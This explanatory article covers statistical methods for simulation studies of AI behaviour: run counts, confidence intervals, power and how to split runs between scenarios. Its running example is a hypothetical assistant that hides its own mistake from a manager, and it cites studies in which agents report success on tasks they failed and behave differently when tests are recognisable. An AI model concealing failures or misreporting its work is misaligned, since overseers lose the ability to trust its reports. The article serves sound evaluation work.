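# Replication counts and representativeness in simulation-based evaluation of AI behaviour

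## What a simulation study of AI behaviour measures

A simulation study of AI behaviour places an AI system in an invented situation and records what it does. Researchers use such studies to look for unwanted conduct, such as deceiving a user or ignoring an instruction, before it appears in ordinary use. The systems tested are mostly large language models, which are programs that generate text piece by piece, and agents, which are language models connected to software tools so that they can read files, send messages or run code. The same system can act differently in identical situations, so researchers often run a situation many times and report the percentage of runs in which the conduct occurs. The reliability of that percentage depends on the number of runs and the choice of situations.

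In a hypothetical study, a research team gives an AI office assistant a mailbox, a folder of spreadsheets and the job of sending a client the quarterly figures. The team arranges the files so that the assistant sends last year's figures by mistake and discovers this a few steps later. A simulated manager then asks how the mailing went, and the assistant can admit the mistake or hide it. The team runs the simulation 100 times, and the assistant hides the mistake in 30 runs.

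The situation, with its roles, goals, tools and starting state, is a *scenario*. Changing the client's name or rewording the manager's question produces a *variant* of the scenario. A *run* is one complete pass through a scenario or variant, and the *replication count* is the number of runs under identical conditions, here 100. (Elsewhere in science, "replication" usually means that other researchers repeat a whole study.) The *behaviour rate* is the probability that the assistant hides the mistake. The team can only estimate this probability from the runs. The assistant hid the mistake in 30 of the 100 runs, but the true rate might well be 25% or 35%.

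Real agents hide failures of this sort. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle built in, such as a broken tool for reading files. They count an agent as deceptive when its final report, taken alone, looks like success but the full record of its actions shows failure. With the file-reading tool broken, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases, the lowest rate of the 11 models, and Kimi-k2 in 97.5%. (Guo and colleagues use "scenario" for subject areas such as medicine; here, each of their tasks is a scenario.) *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes the same pattern on AppWorld, a set of personal-app tasks in which the state of a database shows whether the agent did the job. Among agents that explicitly announce completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success.

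### Why identical runs differ

Most of the variation starts with the way a language model produces text. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the highest scores. If token *i* has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

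pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The tokens' scores stay fixed at 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 while the temperature changes.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
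| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

In an agent, one draw of this kind can change everything after it. The software treats the model's text as an action, a tool carries it out, and the result is added to the model's next input. An office assistant that happens to begin its reply to the manager with "Yes" may therefore go on to act differently than if it had begun with "Actually".

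The tools also add variation. Between runs, a live database can change, a web service can time out, and the time is different. Researchers can make the random draws repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, but as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed cannot keep a web page from changing. To control this variation, researchers need recorded or simulated tool responses, which may not be realistic.

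Setting the temperature to 0 does not always make the text reproducible. The formula has no value at T = 0, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time, a procedure called greedy decoding. Evaluators commonly assume that greedy decoding is reproducible, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how, in practice, the same prompt can yield different text depending on whether the computer processes it alone or in a batch with others.

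The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. For example, a computer can evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. Errors inside a language model are usually far too small to matter unless two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model assigned "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer. In another answer to the same question, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have". In models that write out long chains of reasoning, a different token near the beginning can lead to a different argument and conclusion.

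Explanations differ for why the order of addition varies. Yuan and colleagues point to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects that explanation for ordinary text generation because a processor repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data returns identical results every time. The post attributes the variation to server load. A server groups requests from many users into batches, the batch size affects the order of the sums, and no user controls how many other people are sending requests. To test this, Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".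 With software that kept the order of addition fixed regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is good evidence for the batch explanation in this set-up, though Yuan and colleagues found that changing the type or number of processors can also alter the output.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that coding agents' scores varied from run to run even at temperature 0. Temperature can also change the behaviour a study is trying to measure. One of their agents solved 31.4% of its tasks on average at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. A behaviour rate therefore describes a model together with its settings, instructions and tools. If customers will use a system at temperature 1, a team that tests it at temperature 0 has measured a different system.

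### The two draws behind every result

Run-to-run variation is only half of the chance in a simulation study. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe each result as the product of two draws. A task comes out of a population of tasks, and then a run comes out of the range of things the agent might do when it faces that task. (They call the particular task an "instance" and the run a "sample".)

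A simulation study of AI behaviour is like tossing coins drawn from a bag of bent coins, where each coin has its own chance of landing heads and some kinds of coin are more common than others. Someone who draws one coin and tosses it 100 times learns a good deal about that coin but has still sampled only one coin from the bag, and another thousand tosses will add little to what they know about the bag. Each coin stands for a scenario, its chance of heads for the behaviour rate in that scenario, and each toss for a run. The bag is the *target population*, meaning the situations that the study's conclusions are meant to cover, weighted by how often they occur.

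The overall rate depends on the weights as well as the rates. Milletarì and Kundu give an example with two tasks, which carries over to the office assistant. Suppose that 75% of its mistakes are small slips, which it hides 20% of the time, and 25% are costly errors, which it hides 80% of the time. Over all its mistakes it hides 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%. If a team writes one scenario of each kind, runs each 10,000 times and averages the two results, it will report a figure very close to 50%, and more runs would only bring the figure closer to 50%. The team has measured both rates almost perfectly, but its average is wrong for the population because it gives rare and common mistakes equal weight.

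In most studies, researchers write the scenarios or pick them because they look revealing, rather than drawing them at random. Milletarì and Kundu state that their model assumes random selection from a population, and that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different model.

### Three questions behind one percentage

A reader can take "30%" to mean how often the assistant shows the behaviour in this scenario, across scenarios of this kind, or in real use.

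Repeated runs under identical conditions, with the same model version, temperature, tools and wording, show how the assistant behaves in this scenario. The team can report the uncertainty in the result as a *confidence interval*, a range computed from the data by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For 30 concealments in 100 runs, a standard method gives a 95% interval of about 22% to 40%, and more runs would narrow it. A developer who wants to know whether a new instruction reduces concealment in one scenario already known to cause problems may need nothing more. But the interval accounts only for random variation between runs, and it applies only to this client, this error and this manager.

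A claim about office mistakes in general needs many different scenarios and some account of the population they come from. The same issue arises with benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions used to compare models. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in the set, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the wider universe of similar questions. An evaluator may calculate both from the same answers and get nearly the same percentage, but with different intervals. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, explains that the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also has to allow for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. The office team cannot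 estimate the equivalent uncertainty because a single scenario doesn't show how much the rate changes from one scenario to the next.

Representing real use is harder, because a study must also reflect how often each situation arises. In the tasks of Guo and colleagues, an obstacle always stands in the agent's way. Their percentages describe what agents do once they have hit an obstacle, but a customer would also want to know how often agents hit one. If the file-reading tool broke in one real task out of 500, an agent that kept quiet about it 97.5% of the time would do so in about 0.2% of all tasks. The 1 in 500 figure is made up, and finding the real one would require looking at real use.

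Asking people whether scenarios seem realistic is a partial check on representativeness. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a study of 24 models, participants rated 100 scenarios on qualities including how likely the situation was in real AI use and how natural the exchange felt. Such ratings can screen out situations that no user would create, but the collection is still not a sample of real use, because its scenarios came from automated generators, a tool that searches for worrying behaviour, and hand-written cases based on known incidents.

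In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe a way to get stronger evidence. They argue that the usual pre-release tests cover too few situations, draw on a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs, and are often recognisable as tests, which can change how a model behaves. They instead take a uniform sample of turns from recent real conversations, have the new model write the next reply in each, and use graders to count the misbehaviour. After release, they check the forecast by applying the same graders to real traffic. Written scenarios nearly always lack this last check. Even this method has a limited target population, because the researchers excluded business customers and conversations with file attachments, among others, and they say that their estimates best represent the filtered traffic that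 remained. Their figures would therefore be a poor guide to the behaviour of an office assistant that works mainly with attachments.

### Significance, bias and representativeness

*Statistical significance* is a finding that the data would be improbable if there were no true difference, under the sampling model assumed. Researchers usually report it when they compare two models or two versions of a scenario. Whether a difference is significant depends on the sampling model. NIST notes that, on the same test results, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the second comparison treats the questions as a sample.

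*Bias* is the difference between a procedure's average estimate and the true value. Suppose the office assistant hides its mistake in 45% of runs, and the grader misses one concealment in three. The study will report about 30% whether it uses 100 runs or 100,000, though with 100,000 the confidence interval around that wrong number will be very narrow. Graders do make errors of this kind. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* finds that language models used as judges make mistakes because they treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent finished the job. Concealed failures tend to contain such messages.

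*Representativeness* is how closely the tested scenarios match the target population in the features that affect behaviour. A simulated client doesn't need a typical surname unless surnames change what the assistant does, but whether the manager sounds angry may matter a great deal. When a study uses unrepresentative scenarios to estimate behaviour in real use, the mismatch biases the estimate, and running the same scenarios more times does not reduce that bias.

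Methodologists have long treated these problems separately. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), written for experiments on people who use AI, follows an older social science framework. It distinguishes *statistical conclusion validity*, whether the numbers support the claimed effect, from *external validity*, whether the effect carries over to other people, tasks and settings. The paper recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the customary 0.05, but a study can meet that threshold and still have little or no external validity.

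Suppose a team compares two models in a scenario where the manager threatens to shut the model down over any error. Model A hides its mistake in 300 of 1,000 runs and model B in 240 of 1,000. If the two had the same true rate, a gap this large would occur in roughly one comparison in 400, so the result passes even the stricter threshold. But hardly any real manager makes such a threat. With ordinary managers, the two models might behave alike, or B might hide mistakes more often, and the 2,000 runs provide no evidence about which is true.

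Another team takes 40 mistakes at random from the records of real offices, rebuilds each as a faithful scenario, and runs both models once on each scenario. Model A hides 6 of the mistakes and model B hides 3. The scenarios represent the offices well, but chance could easily produce that gap, so the result is not significant. The team can address this by drawing more cases from the same records. The team with the threatening manager would learn nothing more about those offices by running its scenario another 10,000 times.

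## How many runs a single scenario needs

By repeating a single scenario, a team can measure the behaviour rate within it as precisely as its budget allows. The number of runs needed for a given precision is easy to calculate when each run has a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the office assistant hides its mistake.

### From a margin of error to a number of runs

Score a run 1 if the assistant hides the mistake and 0 if it admits it. If the true behaviour rate is p, the average score is p. A score of 1 lies 1 − p away from that average and a score of 0 lies p away, so the variance (the average squared distance) is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent runs add up, so the total over n runs has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a proportion divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical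 distance between the observed proportion and the true rate:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

When n is large, the observed proportion approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, a result known as the central limit theorem. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. For a margin of error E, the team therefore needs E = z × SE with z = 1.96, and solving for n gives

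n = z²p(1 − p)/E²

The table applies this formula at three behaviour rates, rounding up to whole runs (except that 96.04 appears as 96).

| Margin of error | Rate of 50% | Rate of 30% | Rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 81 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 323 | 139 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 897 | 385 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 8,068 | 3,458 |

The team does not know p before the study, so the cautious choice is to assume 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. With 100 runs, the office team had a margin of about 9 points around 30%, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 8,000 runs.

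A margin of error in percentage points can be misleading when the rate is low. An error of 5 points hardly matters for a rate of 50%, but for a rate of 2% it is larger than the rate. Estimating a 2% rate to within 1 point takes about 750 runs.

The formula holds only if the runs are independent and share the same p. Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2020), in *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models*, count simulations as independent when each has its own random seed and starts from the same initial state. For an AI agent, that means resetting the mailbox before each run and keeping no memory of earlier runs. If the set-up is fully reproducible, ten runs with the same seed give the same result ten times. Pooling runs from several scenarios also breaks the assumption, because runs of the same scenario tend to resemble one another, so pooled runs need a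 different calculation.

### Intervals for small counts

The textbook confidence interval, called the normal or Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed proportion and n is the number of runs. It works badly when the behaviour occurs only a few times. If the assistant never hides the mistake in 20 runs, p̂ and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 20 runs can't prove that concealment is impossible.

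Three other intervals avoid this. The *Wilson interval* consists of every candidate rate p for which the observed proportion lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that the candidate rate itself implies. With x events in n runs, the limits are

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities (the chances of each possible count in n independent runs) instead of the bell curve. If x events are observed, the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would. The *Jeffreys interval* is Bayesian, meaning it starts with a spread of plausible rates and updates it with the data. It takes the middle 95% of a beta distribution (a curve over the range from 0 to 1) with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½, except that the lower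 limit is set to 0 when x is 0.

For 20 runs, the four methods give these 95% intervals:

| Concealments in 20 runs | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% | 0% to 11.7% |
| 1 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 0.5% to 21.1% |
| 2 | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% | 2.1% to 28.4% |
| 6 | 9.9% to 50.1% | 14.5% to 51.9% | 11.9% to 54.3% | 13.6% to 51.7% |

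Statisticians usually judge such methods by their *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 100%, generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed data, also fell short. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones did well even in small samples.

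Bowyer and colleagues' data points are test questions rather than repeated runs, but the arithmetic is the same when the outcomes are independent and share one rate. Their simulation slightly favours the Bayesian method because the analysis assumed the same uniform distribution of rates that generated the data. They also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal-approximation intervals.

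Coverage also varies widely around the 92.5% average. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the normal interval's coverage at particular true rates and found that it changes erratically. With 100 runs, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% and 91.1% if it is 10.7%. Adding runs can also reduce coverage. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 runs and drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the count has to be a whole number. If one event occurs, the interval's upper limit is just above 0.5% with 591 runs but just below it with 592, so the interval no longer contains the true rate. At this rate and number of runs, a count of one comes up about 15% of the time.

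Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for 40 runs or fewer. They call the Clopper–Pearson interval wastefully conservative, because it guarantees at least 95% coverage by being wider than usually necessary. A team that must be able to defend that guarantee might still want it. Wilson is a sensible default for most studies, and the office team's interval of 22% to 40% is a Wilson interval. Common statistical software calculates it in one line, so there is little reason to keep using the normal interval for small counts.

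### When the behaviour never appears

Suppose the assistant admits its mistake in all 100 runs. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of no concealments in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. With no concealments in 100 runs, the upper bound is about 3%. A system that hides its mistake 3% of the time would still show no concealments in about one of every 21 sets of 100 runs.

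The rule gives a one-sided bound, with the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit for 0 in 100 is 3.6%. Either can be right if the team states which kind of bound it is reporting.

Drug-safety specialists use the rule of three when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The same applies to AI graders. If a grader misses one concealment in three, 100 runs with no detected cases put an upper limit of about 3% on the detected rate, but about 4.5% on the true rate.

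The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that uses the rule of three to assign frequency categories to side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. This can make an effect unseen in the trials look more common than it is. An upper bound of 3% is compatible with a true rate of 3%, 0.01% or zero. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and for much rarer behaviour ordinary repetition becomes impractical.

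### Telling two conditions apart

Developers often want to know whether a change made a difference. Suppose the assistant hides its mistake in 5% of runs when the manager's question is neutral, and the team wants to detect whether an impatient question raises this to 10%. Before starting, the team has to choose the study's *power*, the probability of getting a statistically significant result if the difference is real. A common choice is 80%.

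With n runs in each condition, the standard error of the difference is √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n). At the usual 5% threshold, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. The observed difference will fall below the true one about half the time, so a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would give a power of only 50%. For 80% power the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. Setting the difference equal to 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

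n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 10% with 80% power requires 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09)/0.0025, or about 430 runs in each condition. With 90% power, it requires about 580. Distinguishing 5% from 6% with 80% power requires about 8,200, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

If the team used only 100 runs in each condition, its power would be about 27%, and it would probably miss the doubling. Even a significant result would exaggerate the true 5-point difference, because with so few runs only an observed gap of roughly 7 points or more can reach significance. When researchers publish small studies only if they find a significant effect, the reported effects tend to shrink when someone repeats the studies with more runs.

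For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian comparison. They draw several thousand plausible rates for each condition from that condition's beta distribution, subtract the second condition's rates from the first's in pairs, and take the middle 95% of the differences. The share of positive differences estimates the probability that the first condition has the higher rate. People often wrongly think a significance test gives this probability.

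### Run counts in older simulation research

Researchers in other fields have been running simulations with random elements for decades, and the usual approach in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics, starts with a pilot. TxDOT's *Number of Simulation Runs*, guidance from the Texas Department of Transportation on traffic models, tells analysts to make some preliminary runs and calculate their mean x̄ and standard deviation s. They then work out how many runs would bring the error within a chosen fraction e of the mean:

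N = (t × s/(e × x̄))²

Here t serves the same purpose as 1.96 but is larger for small pilots, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. TxDOT generally asks for at least 10 runs and caps the number at 25 per project.

Counts this low can be reasonable for traffic, where each run yields an average over many vehicles. If the standard deviation in a pilot of 10 runs is a tenth of the mean, 6 runs should be enough for a 10% error. Yes-or-no behaviour varies much more. If concealment occurs in 3 of 10 pilot runs, the same formula gives about 1,330 runs for a 10% error (30% give or take 3 points). A team that borrowed the cap of 25 from traffic engineering would learn little about such a rate.

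Ritter, Schoelles and colleagues (2011), in *Determining the Number of Simulation Runs*, looked at the same problem in cognitive modelling, where researchers write programs that imitate human thinking. They reviewed 33 papers from a 2004 conference. More than a third did not report the number of runs, and nearly a quarter used 20 or fewer. Some modellers ran the program once for each human participant in the experiment they were imitating. Ritter and colleagues object that such a program is a theory, and that researchers should work out its predictions instead of taking a small sample of them. Running most programs again also costs little compared with testing people.

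Their example was a program that imitated a person doing repeated subtraction under stress. It made 61 attempts in four minutes on its first run but averaged 54.4 over 100 runs. From the standard deviation of 3.6, they calculated that estimating the average to within half an attempt would take 199 runs.

They also calculated how many runs per condition a comparison needs. They expressed the difference between conditions in standard deviations so one table would work for any kind of outcome, and suggested 90% power when runs take a lot of resources and 99% when they take few.

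| Difference, in standard deviations | Runs for 90% power | Runs for 99% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,178 | 3,528 |
| 0.2 ("small") | 545 | 882 |
| 0.5 ("medium") | 88 | 142 |
| 0.8 ("large") | 34 | 56 |

The labels "small", "medium" and "large" come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen and can be misleading for AI behaviour. A rise in hidden mistakes from 5% to 10% is about 0.19 standard deviations, so it counts as "small" even though the number of mistakes doubles. Ritter and colleagues recommend 150 runs for medium to large effects in their subtraction program, but in the office scenario, 150 runs per condition would detect the doubling less than 40% of the time.

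In a larger review, *Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models*, Secchi and Seri (2016) examined 75 agent-based models from 69 articles on management and social simulation published between 2010 and 2013. These models are programs in which many simple simulated people or firms interact, not language models. Secchi and Seri judged 42 of them underpowered, 10 overpowered and 4 about right. For the remaining 19, the articles gave too little information to calculate power.

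Those numbers depend on assumed effect sizes, one small and one medium, because the reviewers didn't know how large the real effects were. At the 5% threshold, average power was 53% for the small effect and 84% for the medium one, so studies of large effects may have had plenty of runs. Secchi and Seri also hold simulations to a stricter standard than experiments on people, 95% power at a 1% significance threshold, because extra runs are usually easy to add. Only one of the 69 articles used a power analysis to choose its number of runs, a finding that doesn't depend on the assumed effect sizes.

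They worry that overpowered studies, one of which used 10,000 runs for each setting, make trivial differences significant. The test statistic is the observed difference divided by its standard error, which shrinks as 1/√n, so any fixed difference, however small, becomes significant once n is large enough. If the assistant hides its mistake in 30.0% of 100,000 runs with one wording and 30.5% of 100,000 with another, the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal) is about 0.015. Two wordings almost never have exactly the same rate, so with enough runs the team will almost always find a significant difference.

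Secchi and Seri go further and call overpowered simulations less reliable than well-calibrated ones. That seems too strong, since 100,000 runs measure both rates more precisely than 400 do. The mistake is treating a significant difference as an important one. The team can avoid it by deciding beforehand what difference would matter and reporting the interval for the difference, here about 0.1 to 0.9 points. If the team had decided to ignore anything under 3 points, the large study shows that the wording doesn't matter in this scenario.

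### Deciding when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed count. The team chooses a margin of error or a level of statistical power, calculates n, makes all n runs and analyses them once. This is easy to explain and check, but the team may waste runs if its guess about the rate was poor.

A second approach is to keep adding runs until the confidence interval is narrow enough. Vandin and colleagues automated this for economic simulations. Their software makes some runs, calculates a confidence interval for the average, and adds more runs until the width falls below a limit the user sets.

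For yes-or-no outcomes, the choice of interval matters here. If the true rate is 10%, there is a 35% chance that the first 10 runs contain no concealments. In that case the normal interval has zero width, and a team using it would stop and report a rate of 0%. With the Wilson interval and a target width of 10 points, the team would stop after 35 runs if it had seen no concealments, and after 381 runs at the latest. Coverage can still drift a little from 95% because the data influence the stopping point, so a minimum number of runs is a useful precaution.

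Stopping as soon as a result becomes significant is a much more serious problem. Suppose the impatient question has no effect. The team makes 100 runs in each condition and tests the difference at the 5% threshold, which gives a 5% chance of a false positive. If the result isn't significant, the team adds another 100 runs to each condition and tests all the data again. In a further 3.3% of such studies, the difference will be significant on the second test, so the total risk is 8.3%. With five equally spaced tests it is about 14%, with ten 19% and with twenty 25%. The risk grows more slowly than it would for separate experiments because each test reuses the earlier data, but it still approaches 100% if the team keeps adding runs and testing.

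This happens because the team keeps adding runs after a disappointing chance result, which may change, but stops after a pleasing one, before further runs can erase it. The same thing happens less formally when a researcher sees a p-value of 0.08 and decides to make "a few more runs". Secchi and Seri suggest increasing the number of runs after the planned analysis to see when effects that were not significant become so. That may be a useful way to probe a model, but nobody should report the first significant result from it as though it came from a single test.

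One remedy is to plan the checks and use a stricter significance threshold for each. Five equally spaced tests, each at a threshold of about 1.6%, have a combined false-positive risk of 5%.

The statistician Abraham Wald devised another in the 1940s, the *sequential probability ratio test*, which lets the team check the results after every run. Suppose the team would accept a concealment rate of 5% but not one of 10%. The team keeps a score that starts at 1. A concealment is twice as likely at 10% as at 5%, so each one multiplies the score by 0.10/0.05 = 2. An honest answer multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947.

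The team then sets two limits for the score. If it will tolerate a 5% risk of wrongly choosing 10% and a 20% risk of wrongly choosing 5%, Wald's upper limit is (1 − 0.20)/0.05 = 16 and his lower limit is 0.20/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.21. The team keeps making runs until the score either reaches 16, in which case it chooses 10%, or falls to 0.21, in which case it chooses 5%. The test would end after four runs if all of them were concealments, or after 29 if all of them were honest answers.

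By Wald's approximation, this sequential test takes about 80 runs on average if the true rate is 5% and about 92 if it is 10%. A fixed-count test with the same error risks needs about 150. The sequential test gives a narrower answer, though, because it only chooses between two rates the team named in advance. If the true rate is 7%, it tends to take longer and can settle on either rate.

A *confidence sequence* gives an estimate that stays valid however often the team checks the results. It relies on Wald's score. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20. If the chance were higher, quitting at 20 would make money on average, and the game would not be fair.

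To build the sequence, the team keeps a score like this against every possible rate and permanently rules out any rate whose score reaches 20. The true rate has at most a 5% chance of being ruled out at any point in the study. In one simple version, which spreads the bet evenly over all alternative rates, the calculation after n runs and x concealments comes down to keeping each rate q for which

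P(exactly x concealments in n runs, if the rate is q) > 1/(20(n + 1))

For 30 concealments in 100 runs, this gives an interval from about 17% to 46%. The Wilson interval was 22% to 40%, so being able to check the results at any time makes the interval about 60% wider. That is hard to justify for a team that can easily make 400 runs overnight and analyse them in the morning. Accepting the wider interval makes more sense when each run is slow or expensive and someone will be watching the results come in.

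## Dividing a budget between more scenarios and more repeats

A team with a budget of 1,000 runs could make them all in one scenario, or write 100 scenarios and run each ten times. Spreading the runs over many scenarios usually gives a much more accurate estimate of how often the office assistant hides its mistakes in general. The more that rate varies between scenarios, the larger the gain in accuracy.

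### Variance between and within scenarios

Suppose the team draws M scenarios at random from a target population and runs each one N times. Scenario i has a true behaviour rate ρᵢ. Across the population, these rates have mean μ and variance τ², the *between-scenario variance*. The team estimates μ by averaging the M observed rates.

Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of this estimate. Within one scenario, the observed rate misses ρᵢ by a chance error with variance ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ)/N, as in any set of repeated yes-or-no runs. Let σ², the *within-scenario variance*, stand for the average of ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ) over the population. The chance error then has an average variance of σ²/N. The true rate ρᵢ also varies, with variance τ², because the team could have drawn a different scenario. These two sources of variation are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to τ² + σ²/N for a single scenario. Averaging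 over M independent scenarios divides the sum by M:

Var = τ²/M + σ²/(MN)

More repeats shrink σ²/(MN), but τ²/M doesn't contain N and stays the same however many repeats the team makes.

The table shows some ways to divide 1,000 runs between scenarios and repeats, using τ² = 0.04 and σ² = 0.16 as example values. A τ² of 0.04 means that the true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. For yes-or-no outcomes, τ² + σ² always equals μ(1 − μ), so these values fit an average concealment rate of about 28%.

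| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |

If the team kept its ten scenarios and ran each a million times, the standard error would only fall from 6.4 to 6.3 points.

A common mistake is to pool all 1,000 results and use the formula for independent runs, √(0.20/1,000), which gives a standard error of 1.4 points. That is correct for 1,000 different scenarios, but for ten scenarios the real standard error is more than four times as large. Milletarì and Kundu show the same mistake in a simulation with 20 tasks, 20 runs of each, and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The average was 48.25% either way, but the standard error was 7.3 points when the calculation accounted for the grouping by task and 2.5 when it didn't. The incorrect standard error kept shrinking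 as they added runs of the same 20 tasks.

The mistake is easy to avoid by averaging the repeats of each question and calculating the standard error from those averages, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For the office team, that means dividing the standard deviation of the M scenario averages by √M. The averages vary because both the scenarios and the runs differ, so the result includes both kinds of variance, and the team doesn't have to estimate them separately. With only ten scenarios, the team should also multiply the standard error by 2.26 instead of 1.96 to get a 95% interval, because ten averages give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

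### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios:

ICC = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The ICC, which is also the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, is 0.04/0.20 = 0.2 in the example. If the ICC is 0, every scenario has the same rate, and the team can divide its runs among scenarios however it likes. If the ICC is 1, a scenario always ends the same way, so running it again adds no information.

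Substituting the ICC into the variance formula gives

Var = (τ² + σ²)/(MN) × [1 + (N − 1) × ICC]

The part outside the square brackets is the variance for MN independent runs. Survey statisticians call the part inside the *design effect*, and they use it when they interview several people in each household, since members of a household tend to give similar answers. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Ten scenarios with 100 runs each have a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 1,000 runs give about as much precision as 48 runs in separate scenarios. With 100 scenarios and ten runs of each, the design effect is 2.8 and the effective sample size is about 357. As N grows, the effective sample size approaches M/ICC, so at this ICC ten scenarios can never give more precision than 50 independent runs.

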